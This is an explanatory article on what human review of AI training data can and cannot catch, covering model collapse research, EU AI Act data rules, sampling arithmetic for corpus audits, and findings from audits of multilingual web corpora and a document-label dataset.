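# Human review of AI training data and model outputs: what it can and cannot catch

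## What human review of AI training data is, and what it is meant to catch

In human review of AI training data, people read, label, rate or approve text and other material before a developer trains a model on it. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this from a collection of text called the training corpus, and faults in the corpus tend to reappear in its output. Reviewers look for errors, unwanted material and a gradual loss of variety. A person who reads one document at a time can catch many errors and much of the unwanted material, but a loss of variety is much harder to see that way.

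### Where people come into the pipeline

A developer usually starts with web text collected by crawlers, programs that follow links and save pages. Because crawlers save far more than the developer wants, other software then removes menus, advertising and duplicates. It also drops pages that break a rule or score badly with a classifier, a small model that sorts pages into good and bad. Nobody reads all of the text that remains. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which developers count text, and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. If a token is three-quarters of a word, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 375,000 working years to read the Llama 3 corpus once.

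A reviewer at this stage sees a sample of the pages that the filter kept and, if the team is careful, some that it removed. The team can calculate how large the sample needs to be. The reviewer decides whether each page belongs in the corpus, and the team uses the combined verdicts to judge how well the filter works. A single verdict has little effect on the corpus, but the combined verdicts can lead the team to change the filter, which can add or remove millions of pages. Some teams also use the verdicts to train the classifier.

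After this first round of training, a model can continue a text but follows instructions poorly, so developers pay people to write demonstrations. The writer sees a request, say from a tenant who wants to dispute a deposit, and writes the answer the model should give. Labellers have the smaller task of looking at a comment or picture and picking a category from a list. In both cases people make the data, and review means that a second person checks their work against written guidelines.

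People then rate the model's answers. A rater sees a request with two or more answers and chooses the best one, and this choice is called a preference rating. Developers commonly train a second model on many such ratings to predict which answer people would prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The preferences of a few hundred raters can therefore influence far more answers than they rated. But a rater sees only the answers on the screen, not the thousands that the model would give to similar requests.

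The last stage feeds model outputs back in as training data. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) lists some well-known cases. The language model Orca was trained on answers by ChatGPT and GPT-4, Phi-3 relied heavily on text from larger models, and the image generator DALL·E 3 was trained on captions that another model had rewritten. A reviewer of such synthetic data typically sees a sample, or only the items that an automatic check has flagged, and decides what to keep. Synthetic data also gets in without anyone deciding to include it, because crawlers save whatever people have published with a model's help.

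### Ten good stories, and ten good stories with one plot

Item defects are faults that a reader can see in one document taken alone. For example, a reviewer approving short children's stories in batches of ten might find one story that breaks off mid-sentence and another that calls its hero Tom at the start and Tim at the end. Any reader would catch some of these defects, such as this output from a badly degraded model, quoted by Gerstgrasser and colleagues: "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant, twice would measure how much she lovedk."

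Suppose two batches of ten stories contain no mistakes. The first batch has ten different plots, such as a girl finding a fossil or a baker losing his sense of smell. In every story in the second batch, a child loses a pet, a neighbour finds it, and everybody eats cake. A reviewer who judges the stories one at a time will pass all twenty and will be right about each of them. But the reviewer will miss the repetition in the second batch, which is visible only when the stories are compared.

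Narrowing, which researchers also call homogenisation, is a loss of variety in a set compared with a reference sample, which is an earlier or independently collected set. Ten lost-pet stories show no narrowing if their publisher has only ever printed lost-pet stories. To notice narrowing, a reviewer needs to see the rest of the set and a reference sample, but the ordinary review screen shows neither. Reviewers can also cause narrowing by repeatedly choosing the same kind of item.

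### How variety can disappear without anyone choosing it

The best-known account of such a loss concerns models trained on the output of earlier models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) calls this process model collapse and divides it into two phases. In early collapse, a model loses information about the rare content in the tails of the data. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies far less.

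The main cause is sampling, which affects even a model that makes no mistakes. In an example adapted from Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs*, a corpus of 1,000 cat stories has exactly one about a hairless cat. A perfect model of this corpus writes about a hairless cat one time in a thousand. If it writes 1,000 new stories, the chance that none of them has a hairless cat is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. A model trained only on stories without hairless cats can't write about them, and neither can any later generation. If some hairless cats remain, the next generation may still lose them in the same way. Shumailov and colleagues prove that repeating this kind of process eventually leaves only one kind of item, and that each kind's chance of being the one left equals its share at the start. The hairless cat therefore has a 99.9% chance of eventually disappearing.

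A model's errors may also arise because it is too simple for its data, as when someone fits one bell curve to a distribution with two humps, or because of the training procedure's own biases.

For the language experiment, the team took OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia text. That model then generated an artificial dataset of the same size in blocks of 64 tokens, which was used to train the next model, and the process was repeated for each later generation. The team measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts real text poorly. Training on the real articles lowered it from 115 to 34. Later generations, trained only on generated text, scored 20 to 28 points worse. In a second version, each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. In one run, the ninth generation responded to a prompt about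 medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The jackrabbits are easier for a reviewer to catch because they are an item defect. In the same experiment, the models also drifted towards passages to which the first model would have assigned high probability, and such passages do not look wrong. The size of this drift probably depended partly on the team's use of beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations and so leaves out rare wording from the start. Gerstgrasser and colleagues later found that error rose faster when they sampled at a low temperature, which also favours likely words.

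### The accumulation reply

In the more extreme of the two versions, the experimenters discard the old data at every step. Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that real training sets keep their old pages as new ones are added. They trained small language models, of 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a set of 470 million tokens of very simple stories, and had each model write a new set of the same size. Error on test stories rose from generation to generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old. Models still got worse, though more slowly, when the training set was purely synthetic and grew at the same pace, so the quantity of data alone did not explain the difference.

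For linear regression, where the mathematics has an exact solution, the reason is visible. Write c for σ²d/(T − d − 1), where σ² is the noise in the data, d the number of input variables and T the number of examples that each round adds. Then the test error after n rounds is

- c × n, if each round replaces the data;
- c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), if the data accumulate.

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64, however many rounds follow. The n-th batch is only 1/n of the accumulated data, and because the error is squared, its noise is weighted by 1/n². After ten rounds, the error is 10c when data is replaced and about 1.55c when it accumulates.

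This result is strong evidence about error but weaker evidence about variety. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories set, so even the "real" data in the text experiment were synthetic, and the experiment cannot show what happens to the variety in human writing. Average error is also a poor measure of what happens to rare content, because rare content contributes little to the average.

In the paper's image test, the team trained image generators on CelebA, a set of 200,000 pictures of faces. When generated images replaced the earlier training data, the output shrank to what was in effect one face. Adding generated images to the earlier data avoided this collapse, but error still rose slowly. The faces went on varying in major ways such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. Someone approving these pictures one by one would have had nothing to flag, because nothing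 is wrong with any single picture of a face without glasses.

### Where the debate stands in 2026

Part of the disagreement was over definitions. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of them in conflict. In one case, two teams disagreed about a graph in which an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team considered this collapse because the error had risen, while the other did not because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic scenarios mostly depend on unrealistic conditions, such as deleting all earlier data, but that the threat to rare content is real. Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation paper, so he is not a neutral judge of the dispute, but anyone can check the conflicting definitions.

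Researchers now broadly agree that keeping real data helps, but they have not settled how much is enough. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats a high share of real data as critical and warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from getting better at generalising. However, *Position* (2026), a paper on the danger to low-resource communities, acknowledges work in which models stabilise after some generations. These findings are partly compatible, since a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) call the exact minimum ratio of human to synthetic data an open question. They argue that an earlier formal bound can be uninformative for data with very many dimensions,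 and derive guarantees of their own.

Two further results from 2026 concern variety. Wei and colleagues analyse networks of models that learn from one another's output. In theory and in their tests on small image data, such a network can be stable if the weight of synthetic data is small enough, but the differences between the models still shrink. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports on a Llama 3 model that learned from accumulated synthetic data and then took a test of school mathematics. Skills that were already strong could get stronger while weak ones decayed, a pattern that an overall score can hide.

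Shumailov told Science News that model collapse is unlikely to affect users of large companies' products, because those companies check heavily for drift in their data and would notice it early. He was more worried about people who build models on a small scale. A drift check compares one body of data with another, which is different from reading documents and approving them.

### Why people do the reviewing, and what the law asks

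Software can find duplicates across billions of pages, which no person could do. People judge meaning, such as whether a label fits what the writer intended, whether an answer would mislead a tenant asking about a deposit, or whether a word is a joke or a slur in a particular dialect. Language models now do some of this grading too, but a model that grades text may have the same weaknesses as the model that wrote it. People are also needed because somebody has to answer for the decision to use a data set if it turns out to be harmful, and a filter can't be held responsible.

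The law is another reason to review data, though it requires less reading than one might expect. Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets rules for the data behind high-risk AI systems. These are systems for certain listed uses, such as recruitment or biometric identification (Annex III), and systems that form part of regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, training, validation and testing data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The data must also have appropriate statistical properties, including for the people on whom the system will be used, and take account of the setting in which it will operate.

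Developers need data governance practices that cover where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, what they are supposed to measure, and which gaps remain. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. That situation also fits the feedback loop behind model collapse fairly well, although the clause is about bias.

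The article's requirement that data be free from errors applies to individual items, but its requirements on representativeness and statistical properties apply to the whole set, so a provider could approve every document and still fail to meet them. The article does not say that a person must read the data, and it applies only to high-risk systems, not to language models in general.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Its recitals cite delays in technical standards and national assessment frameworks. The amendment also moved the permission to process sensitive personal data for bias detection from Article 10 to a new Article 4a, and widened it. Under the text in the EU's Official Journal,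 the rules cover high-risk systems that were on the market before the start date only if their design changes significantly after it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

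## Deciding how many documents to read and which ones

Article 10 sets no minimum number of documents for people to read, so each team has to decide for itself. Nobody can read a whole corpus, and some recent ones would take even longer than the 375,000 working years estimated for Llama 3. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six openly released language models, four of which were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. Reading them would take about 550,000 working years of 2,000 hours each, at the same 250 words a minute and three-quarters of a word per token.

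The total reading time depends on the number of words per token. *Towards Faster Language Model Inference Using Mixture-of-Experts Flow Matching* (2026) reports that texts from FineWiki and FineWeb, collections of Wikipedia and web pages, average 501 words and 770 tokens. That is 0.65 words per token, which lowers the total to about 480,000 years. The counts in *Common Corpus* (2025) give only 0.27 words per token for code, but few people read code at 250 words a minute.

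Repetition makes a bigger difference. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 23.8 trillion training tokens, of which only 13.7 trillion are unique, because training repeated much of the material. A person needs to read each document only once, which would take about 300,000 years instead of 515,000, at 0.65 words per token.

The time per document is more useful for planning a review. The K2 Team counted 6.75 trillion tokens in 7.75 billion web documents. The average document therefore has about 870 tokens, or 570 words, and takes a little over two minutes to read. At two minutes each, one person can read 60,000 documents a year, less than a thousandth of one percent of the collection. A team therefore needs to know what it can learn from a few hundred or a few thousand documents.

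### The chance of catching a defect at least once

Suppose that a share p of the documents has a certain defect (the prevalence) and that a reviewer flags a share s of the defective ones (the sensitivity). If the reviewer draws one document at random, the chance that it is defective and that the reviewer flags it is p × s. The chance of no catch is 1 − ps. For n independent draws, the chance of no catch at all is (1 − ps)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is

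1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ.

Vets use the same formula to judge whether a country is free of a cattle disease (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*). The formula leaves out false alarms, which vets can usually ignore because they investigate every positive test until they confirm or dismiss it. A second reader can do the same for every flagged document.

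If one document in 1,000 is defective, a perfect reviewer who reads 300 has a 26% chance of finding a defect. After ten hours of work, this reviewer will most likely report that nothing is wrong. The chance of finding no defects in n documents is (1 − ps)ⁿ, where p is the share of documents that are defective and s is the share of defects the reviewer catches. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, set this to 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ps), or roughly 3/(ps). The table shows the number of documents needed for a perfect reviewer and for one who catches 70% of defects. A team has to measure its reviewers' actual catch rate, for instance by mixing in documents with known faults.

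| Prevalence | Affected documents among 7.75 billion | Documents to read, perfect reviewer | Documents to read, 70% sensitivity | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 77.5 million | 299 | 427 | 10 to 14 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.75 million | 2,995 | 4,279 | 100 to 143 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 775,000 | 29,956 | 42,795 | 1,000 to 1,430 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 7,750 | 3.0 million | 4.3 million | 100,000 to 143,000 |

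The size of the corpus does not appear in the formula. Reading 2,995 random documents gives the same 95% chance for a corpus of ten million documents as for one of seven billion. But a defect just rare enough to be missed affects far more documents in the larger corpus.

So the team has to decide beforehand how rare a defect it wants to be able to find. Meletis and colleagues describe a way to decide this by minimizing the cost of testing plus the expected damage from a missed infection. For a training corpus, the damage depends on the defect. The K2 Team did not check most of its synthetic data for correctness, because it reasoned that a wrong answer still comes with thousands of tokens of valid steps. It did remove texts that broke off early or repeated themselves endlessly. A team with that view can accept a fairly high rate of wrong sums. It would probably not accept the same rate of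 pages with people's bank details, but if one page in a million has them, a perfect reviewer would need about 50 years of reading for a 95% chance of seeing one, so software has to do that search.

A reviewer who judges documents one at a time can't detect narrowing, such as ten stories that share a plot. For this fault, s in the formula is zero, so the chance of catching it is also zero, however many documents the reviewer reads.

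### When reviewers find nothing

Suppose a perfect reviewer reads n documents and finds no defects. Some may still exist in the unread documents, and the usual upper limit on their prevalence, p, is the value at which the chance of finding none is only 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the limit is close to 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. Finding no defects in 300 documents puts the limit at 1%, and finding none in 3,000 puts it at 0.1%. If the reviewer catches only a share s of the defects, the limit rises to 3/(ns).

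The 3 in the rule of three gives 95% confidence. Replacing it with 2.3 gives 90%, and 4.6 gives 99%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule only for samples larger than 30. It also advises readers who see a claim that a drug had no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Similar questions apply to a claim that a corpus has no garbled text.

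One reviewer can read 1,200 documents in a 40-hour week. If the reviewer finds nothing, the detection limit of the review is 0.25% with perfect sensitivity and 0.36% with 70% sensitivity. In the K2 Team's web collection, 0.36% would be about 28 million documents. The team can calculate this limit before anyone starts reading.

The limit applies to the group from which the reviewers sampled. If they read 3,000 documents, 30 of them in Tamil, and find no defects, the upper limit on the defect rate is 0.1% for the corpus but about 10% for its Tamil part. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same use of the rule for age and gender groups in drug trials, and warns that it can make a side effect that nobody has observed look more common than it is. The Tamil limit is high because the reviewers read so few Tamil documents, and it is not evidence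 that 10% of the Tamil part is defective.

Finding no defects in a sample also doesn't make the corpus 95% likely to be clean. Suppose a supplier delivers 100 crawls, of which 90 have a defect in one document per 1,000 and ten don't have it. A review with a 95% chance of detecting the defect will miss it in 4.5 of the 90 on average, and will pass all ten clean crawls. So 4.5 of the 14.5 crawls that pass, or 31%, have the defect. If only half of the supplier's crawls had the defect, the share among those that pass would be about 5%. Meletis and colleagues distinguish the chance of detecting a defect from the chance that a corpus that passes still has it. The second always depends on an assumption about how common the defect was before the review.

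Teams can also misread a positive result. A review planned to detect a defect that occurs in one document in 1,000 may well find a much rarer one. If a defect occurs in one document in 10,000, a perfect reviewer who reads 3,000 documents still has a 26% chance of finding it. The European Food Safety Authority's *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* makes this point about animal disease. If all tests are negative, prevalence is probably below the chosen threshold, but one positive test does not show that it is above the threshold.

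The rule of three applies to good content as well as to defects, which limits what sampling can reveal about lost variety. In the corpus of 1,000 cat stories, one story had a hairless cat. In a much larger corpus with the same share, a reviewer who reads 300 stories has a 74% chance of finding no hairless cat even if nothing has been lost, so finding none is weak evidence of loss. To show that a share has changed, a team has to compare two samples, which must be very large if the content is rare.

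### Random samples

In a simple random sample, every document has the same chance of selection, so the team can use the share of defective documents in the sample to estimate the share in the whole corpus. It has to correct only for reviewers' errors.

Estimating how common a defect is usually takes more reading than detecting it. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, works through a case in which about 15% of cattle are likely to have antibodies to brucellosis. To estimate the share to within three percentage points with 95% confidence, a vet has to test 545 animals. That margin is a fifth of the expected 15%. For a defect in one document per 1,000, the same relative precision requires reading about 96,000 documents by Stevenson's formula, which takes 3,200 hours, compared with about 100 hours to detect the defect.

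Drawing at random is easy to get wrong, because a corpus is a set of large files and the convenient method is to open one and start reading. Neighbouring documents may come from the same website and share its faults. Stevenson gives the correction for such clusters, called the design effect:

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ,

where b is the number of items taken from each cluster and ρ is the share of the total variation that lies between clusters. If reviewers read ten pages from each of 300 websites, and ρ is 0.2, D is 2.8. Their 3,000 pages are then worth about as much as 1,070 independent ones. In the extreme case where all pages on a site are equally good or bad, ρ is 1 and the 3,000 pages are worth 300.

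The K2 Team avoided this problem for its training files by shuffling the entire collection. Its software assigned each document to a random partition and then shuffled every partition, so the first hundred documents in a file are effectively a random sample. The team also wrote a small program that displays random documents from any file in the corpus. It counts this kind of reading among its most valuable practices because the reading exposed many processing faults.

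### Stratified samples

A random sample can miss a small source entirely. If one source supplies 0.1% of the documents and every one of them is corrupt, a reader of 300 random documents has only a 26% chance of seeing any. The team can avoid this with a stratified sample, which divides the corpus into groups, such as sources or languages, and draws at random from each. Five documents from the corrupt source would be enough to reveal the problem.

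*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, reports that the team had already accepted the Thamizhmalai corpus when reading samples showed that placeholders had replaced the numbers and English words in its text. The team removed the whole source. Natural text in the K2-Horizon web collection comes from 19 sources, so five documents from each would make 95, which would take a little over three hours to read at two minutes each. The collection includes books and court rulings, and a reviewer would have time for only a few pages of each.

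If every group has enough documents, a stratified sample can also be used to estimate prevalence in each group and, after weighting, in the whole corpus. The weighting is unnecessary if the team samples each group in proportion to its size. Stevenson notes that a stratified sample is more precise than a simple random sample if documents differ little within groups and a lot between them. Grouping documents by source meets this condition when each source has its own typical faults.

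But grouping documents helps only if the fault is concentrated in certain groups. Finding five good documents from a source shows that the source isn't entirely corrupt, but it is only weak evidence against a fault in 2% of its documents.

### Risk-based samples

Reviewers who already have an idea where the defects are can use risk-based sampling, which means reading more documents from the groups that look worst. *Risk-Targeted Selection of Agricultural Holdings for Post-Epidemic Surveillance* estimates the gain for vets searching for undiscovered infections. With perfect information about each farm's risk, they needed 184 visits for a 95% chance of detection, compared with 945 if they chose farms at random. Targeting still did better than random selection when the vets knew the risk status of only a fifth of the farms.

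For a corpus, the score from an automatic quality filter can serve as the risk information. The K2 Team sorted its web documents into five quality tiers, and the lowest has 13% of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of the documents in this tier are garbled, but only 0.2% of the others. The prevalence in the collection is then

0.13 × 5% + 0.87 × 0.2% = 0.82%.

For a 95% chance of finding garbled text, a perfect reviewer needs about 360 random documents, but only 59 from the lowest tier.

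Suppose the team reads 900 documents from the lowest tier and 100 from the rest. It can expect about 45 of the 1,000 to be garbled, or 4.5%, which is more than five times the true prevalence. To correct this, the team multiplies the rate in each group by that group's share of the corpus and adds the results, as in the sum above. If it had read only the lowest tier, it would have no rate for the other 87% of the corpus, and weighting could not make up for that. Even 100 documents are too few to estimate that group's rate well. They will probably include no garbled text, and by the rule of three up to 3% of the group could still be garbled.

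The K2 Team saw this difference in its mathematics data. Its members looked at the problems for which models had written the longest reasoning, expecting to see the hardest ones. Most of them asked whether a large number was prime, or what its prime factors were. Depending on the model, such problems accounted for 59% or 70% of the answers that exceeded the length limit, but only 4% of all problems. Anyone who had taken the long answers as typical would have misjudged the whole set. But the targeted search worked well for finding flaws in the data, and the team left these problems out when it later produced tutoring dialogues.

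When a risk-based sample finds no faults, the result is harder to interpret than it would be for a random sample. Stevenson's formulas for this design require the relative risk of each group as well as its share of the population. If a team assumes that garbled text is 25 times as common in the lowest tier as elsewhere, when it is actually no more common there, the team will claim a much lower detection limit than its reading supports. It will also have read very little of the material in which nobody expected a fault.

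### Accepting or rejecting a batch in two stages

Factories use samples to decide whether to accept a delivery. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the simplest plan specifies how many items to inspect and how many defective ones to tolerate. A developer could do the same with each month's crawl or each delivery from a labelling company.

A two-stage plan saves work when the first sample is enough to decide. The US Department of Defense's *Double Sampling Plan* (1991) is one such plan, covering batches, or lots, of various sizes. For a lot of more than 100,000 items, the inspector examines 52, accepts the lot if none is defective, and rejects it if seven or more are. If one to six are defective, the inspector examines another 52 and accepts the lot if the two samples contain six or fewer defective items in total.

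If each document takes two minutes, a reviewer needs under two hours for the first stage and about three and a half for the full plan. At the first stage, a lot with 20% defects fails about 92% of the time, and one with 0.2% defects passes about 90% of the time. Usually, only lots that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad need the second reading.

As intended, the plan has a 90% chance of rejecting a lot with 10% defects. But by the same arithmetic, it accepts a lot with 5% defects about 74% of the time, and one with 1% almost always. These figures assume that inspectors catch every defect. If they catch only 70%, a lot with 10% defects appears to have 7%, and they accept it about 40% of the time instead of 10%.

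A developer who accepts a batch under this plan therefore knows only that it would probably have rejected a very bad one. The batch may still have many defects, and one garbled page in 20 would worry most teams. The team can set a stricter standard, but it may then have to read far more documents. By the earlier arithmetic, rejecting batches with one defect in 1,000 at least 95% of the time requires reading about 3,000 documents, even if the team rejects a batch for a single defect in the sample.

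### What a review record has to state

"Two people reviewed 1,200 documents" is a statement about effort, and an outsider can't tell from it what the reviewers could have missed. Meletis and colleagues describe a similar problem in the cattle trade, where countries test in such different ways that their claims to be free of a disease are hard to compare. Their remedy is to set a standard for the confidence that a programme achieves and to leave the choice of methods open. For a corpus review, this means that the record must include the detection limit and everything that someone would need to recalculate it:

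- the corpus and version from which the team drew, the stage of processing, and whether it drew documents, lines or tokens;
- how it drew them, with the groups, the number from each, and any weights;
- how many documents it planned to read and why, how many people actually read, and what happened to the rest;
- who read them, in which languages, with what definition of a defect, and with what measured sensitivity;
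- how many defects they found, and the detection limit for the corpus and for every group about which the team makes a claim.

Whether reviewers sample by document or by token matters because long documents supply more of the training text. The lowest tier of the K2 Team's collection has 13% of the documents but only 6.5% of the tokens. Text that is repeated during training also makes up a larger share of what the model sees. Code is 27% of Beam's unique tokens but 35% of the tokens it trained on, so a sample of unique documents would understate how much a defect in code affects training.

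Nobody can repeat a review without knowing which version of the corpus the sample came from. In August 2026, *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) compared published figures on the formatting of six corpora with figures from fresh samples, and found clear agreement for three. It could not recheck a seventh, the Pile, because the copy still available lacks five of the original parts, including a large collection of books, so a fresh sample from it would describe a different corpus.

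Medical research offers a model for explaining how many documents were read. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a reporting guideline, recommends that researchers explain how they chose their sample size. In one of its examples, a Swedish team expected preventable harm in about 5% of hospital admissions and calculated that 2,000 admissions would give an estimate to within one percentage point. The team drew extra records because it expected a tenth of them to be missing or incomplete. A corpus reviewer who skips long pages, or pages in a language that nobody on the team can read, also loses part of the sample and should report how many pages were skipped.

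*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), an audit of multilingual web text, is a good example of how to report a sample. It states that the sample was 100 random lines per language, that one person judged each line, and that the lines covered between 0.00004% and 0.002% of the sentences in each data set. It also warns that the sample is not an unbiased picture of the whole, because small languages got as many lines as large ones.

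With these details, the statement about two people and 1,200 documents might read: "We drew 1,200 documents at random from the 947 million in the top quality tier, after filtering. One of two reviewers read each document. They caught 70% of the garbled texts in a test and found none in the sample. We had a 95% chance of detecting garbled text if it affected at least 0.36% of the tier, or about 3.4 million documents."

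## What auditors find and miss when they read samples of a training corpus

In the 2021 audit by Kreutzer and colleagues, 51 volunteers read about 21,000 lines of web text. This was a tiny part of the collections the lines came from, but it was enough to show that some published data sets contained nothing usable. Later auditors had better data and asked different questions, and their results give a fairly clear idea of which faults a reader can be expected to find.

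### A hundred lines per language

The volunteers examined five public collections that researchers were already using to train translation and language models. CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix contain pairs of sentences in two languages, while OSCAR and mC4 contain text in single languages. The team treated each language in each collection as a separate corpus and sampled 205 of them. Volunteers marked every line as correct, a wrong translation, text in the wrong language, or something other than language, such as a part number or a row of broken characters. Their instructions were to forgive translation mistakes if most of the meaning came across, so the results are closer to an upper limit on quality than to an average.

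In 87 of the 205 corpora, fewer than half of the lines were usable, and in 15, no lines were correct. Much of the Shona text in mC4 was actually Kinyarwanda, and much of the Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana. In CCAligned, the sampled Urdu text was fully correct in the usual script, but only 0.5% correct in the version that was supposed to be in Latin letters.

Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that a quick look at 100 sentences can be enough to find major problems, and the arithmetic supports this. A corpus that is half rubbish has almost no chance of looking clean in 100 random lines. If all 100 lines are bad, the rule of three puts the share of good text at no more than about 3%. But for a corpus near 50%, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so a few of the 87 may actually fall on the other side of 50%. A sample of 100 lines is also far too small to find rare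 faults.

Rating 100 lines took between two minutes and two hours, depending on the text and on how well the volunteer knew the language. Where the team had no speaker of a language, volunteers used dictionaries and web searches. To test this approach, a non-speaker repeated some of the ratings. Across ten CCAligned corpora, the non-speaker and the proficient speaker agreed on whether a line was usable 79% of the time on average (range 64% to 96%). That is accurate enough to recognise a corpus in which nearly everything is wrong, but not to estimate the error rate of a decent one, because the reader's mistakes could easily outnumber those in the text.

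One reason so few people had complained about these corpora, which had been public for some time, is that developers mostly tested the large languages. More than 63% of the sentences in mC4 are in its eight largest languages, and the text in all eight was nearly perfect. When every language counts equally, 28% of the mC4 lines that the volunteers read were faulty, but weighting the languages by size lowers this to 7%. A reviewer who sampled from the whole collection would probably have read no Shona and would have correctly reported that most of the text was fine.

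### Fifty documents from each group of crawls

*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer collection of about 8 trillion tokens in 193 languages, taken from the Internet Archive and Common Crawl, which both save copies of web pages. The readers saw text that the team's software had already cleaned fairly thoroughly by removing very short pages, pages from known adult sites, pages with a low quality score, and pages whose language it could not identify with reasonable confidence.

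Team members read documents in 22 languages that they spoke. For each language, they read 200 random documents, 50 from each of four groups: older and newer crawls by the Internet Archive, and older and newer crawls by Common Crawl. Russian was the exception, with three people reading 600. The readers did not know which crawl a document came from. If it was longer than 1,000 characters, they saw two 500-character excerpts. For each document, they judged whether it was mostly in the right language, whether it looked like pornography, and whether most of it looked unnatural, for example because it was a list of search terms or a leftover menu.

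| Language | Wrong language | Pornographic | Unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asturian | 31% | 0% | 28% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 11% | 0% | 3% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7% | 0% | 3% |
| Turkish | 1% | 6% | 10% |
| Chinese | 1% | 0% | 25% |
| Iranian Persian | 1% | 0% | 25% |
| Russian | 2% | 2% | 18% |
| English | 0% | 1% | 13% |
| German | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Bengali | 0% | 1% | 0% |

For most of the 22 languages, the rates of wrong-language and pornographic text were between 0% and 3%. Unnatural text was much more common, at about 10% on average. Asturian had the highest rate of wrong-language text, and most of its misplaced documents were in Spanish or one of Spain's smaller languages. The older audit similarly found that software tends to confuse a small language with a larger relative.

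The figures are rough. In a sample of 200 documents, a rate of 1% means two documents, and the 25% for Chinese has a 95% confidence interval from 18% to 31%. The four groups of crawls supply only about 52% of the text in the collection, so the rates do not describe all of it. They also do not cover the other 171 languages. The team chose languages that its members could read, which included few of the small African languages that did so badly in 2021.

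The inspection was most useful for comparing sources. A document from the newer Common Crawl pages was about half as likely to look unnatural as one from the other three groups. The team needed the documents from all 22 languages to establish this, because no single language had enough. It had divided the sample this way to learn which crawls to use for its next release, and the readers gave it a usable answer.

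Burchell and colleagues found one serious fault by testing models, not by reading samples. Their software had replaced Chinese punctuation marks, and probably Japanese and Korean ones, with Latin marks, which lowered the scores for these languages. It is unclear whether the inspected documents had this fault, because the team processed single-language text and translated pairs separately. Either way, the readers were not asked about punctuation.

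### Reading every page

People rarely read a whole data set, but *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes a team that did. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from the archives of American tobacco companies, each with one of 16 labels such as letter, memo, invoice or budget. Developers use 320,000 of the pages to train models that sort documents by type, and 40,000 to test them. Seven undergraduate volunteers checked all the labels over about two years. They worked through batches of 1,000 pages with the same label and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each page. The project lead then reviewed every "no" and "unsure" and some of the "yes" answers.

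About 10.5% of the labels were wrong. In roughly half of these cases, the page fitted none of the 16 categories. In the others, a different label was correct or more than one applied. The share of wrong labels ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for pages labelled as letters, many of which were memos. Among the test pages, 11.8% of the labels were wrong or doubtful. The best published model has a reported error rate of 1.2% on those pages, which makes little sense if so many of the labels used to score it are wrong.

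The volunteers needed definitions of the categories, and the original release had none. The auditors wrote their own after looking through 16,000 pages, and revised them as difficult cases came up. Some of the errors therefore depend on decisions that others might have made differently. For example, both "budget" and "invoice" contained scanned cheques. The auditors assigned cheques to "budget" because they were more common there, so every cheque labelled "invoice" counted as an error. Such decisions don't explain the pages that fit no category, but they do mean that the 10.5% error rate depends on the auditors' definitions.

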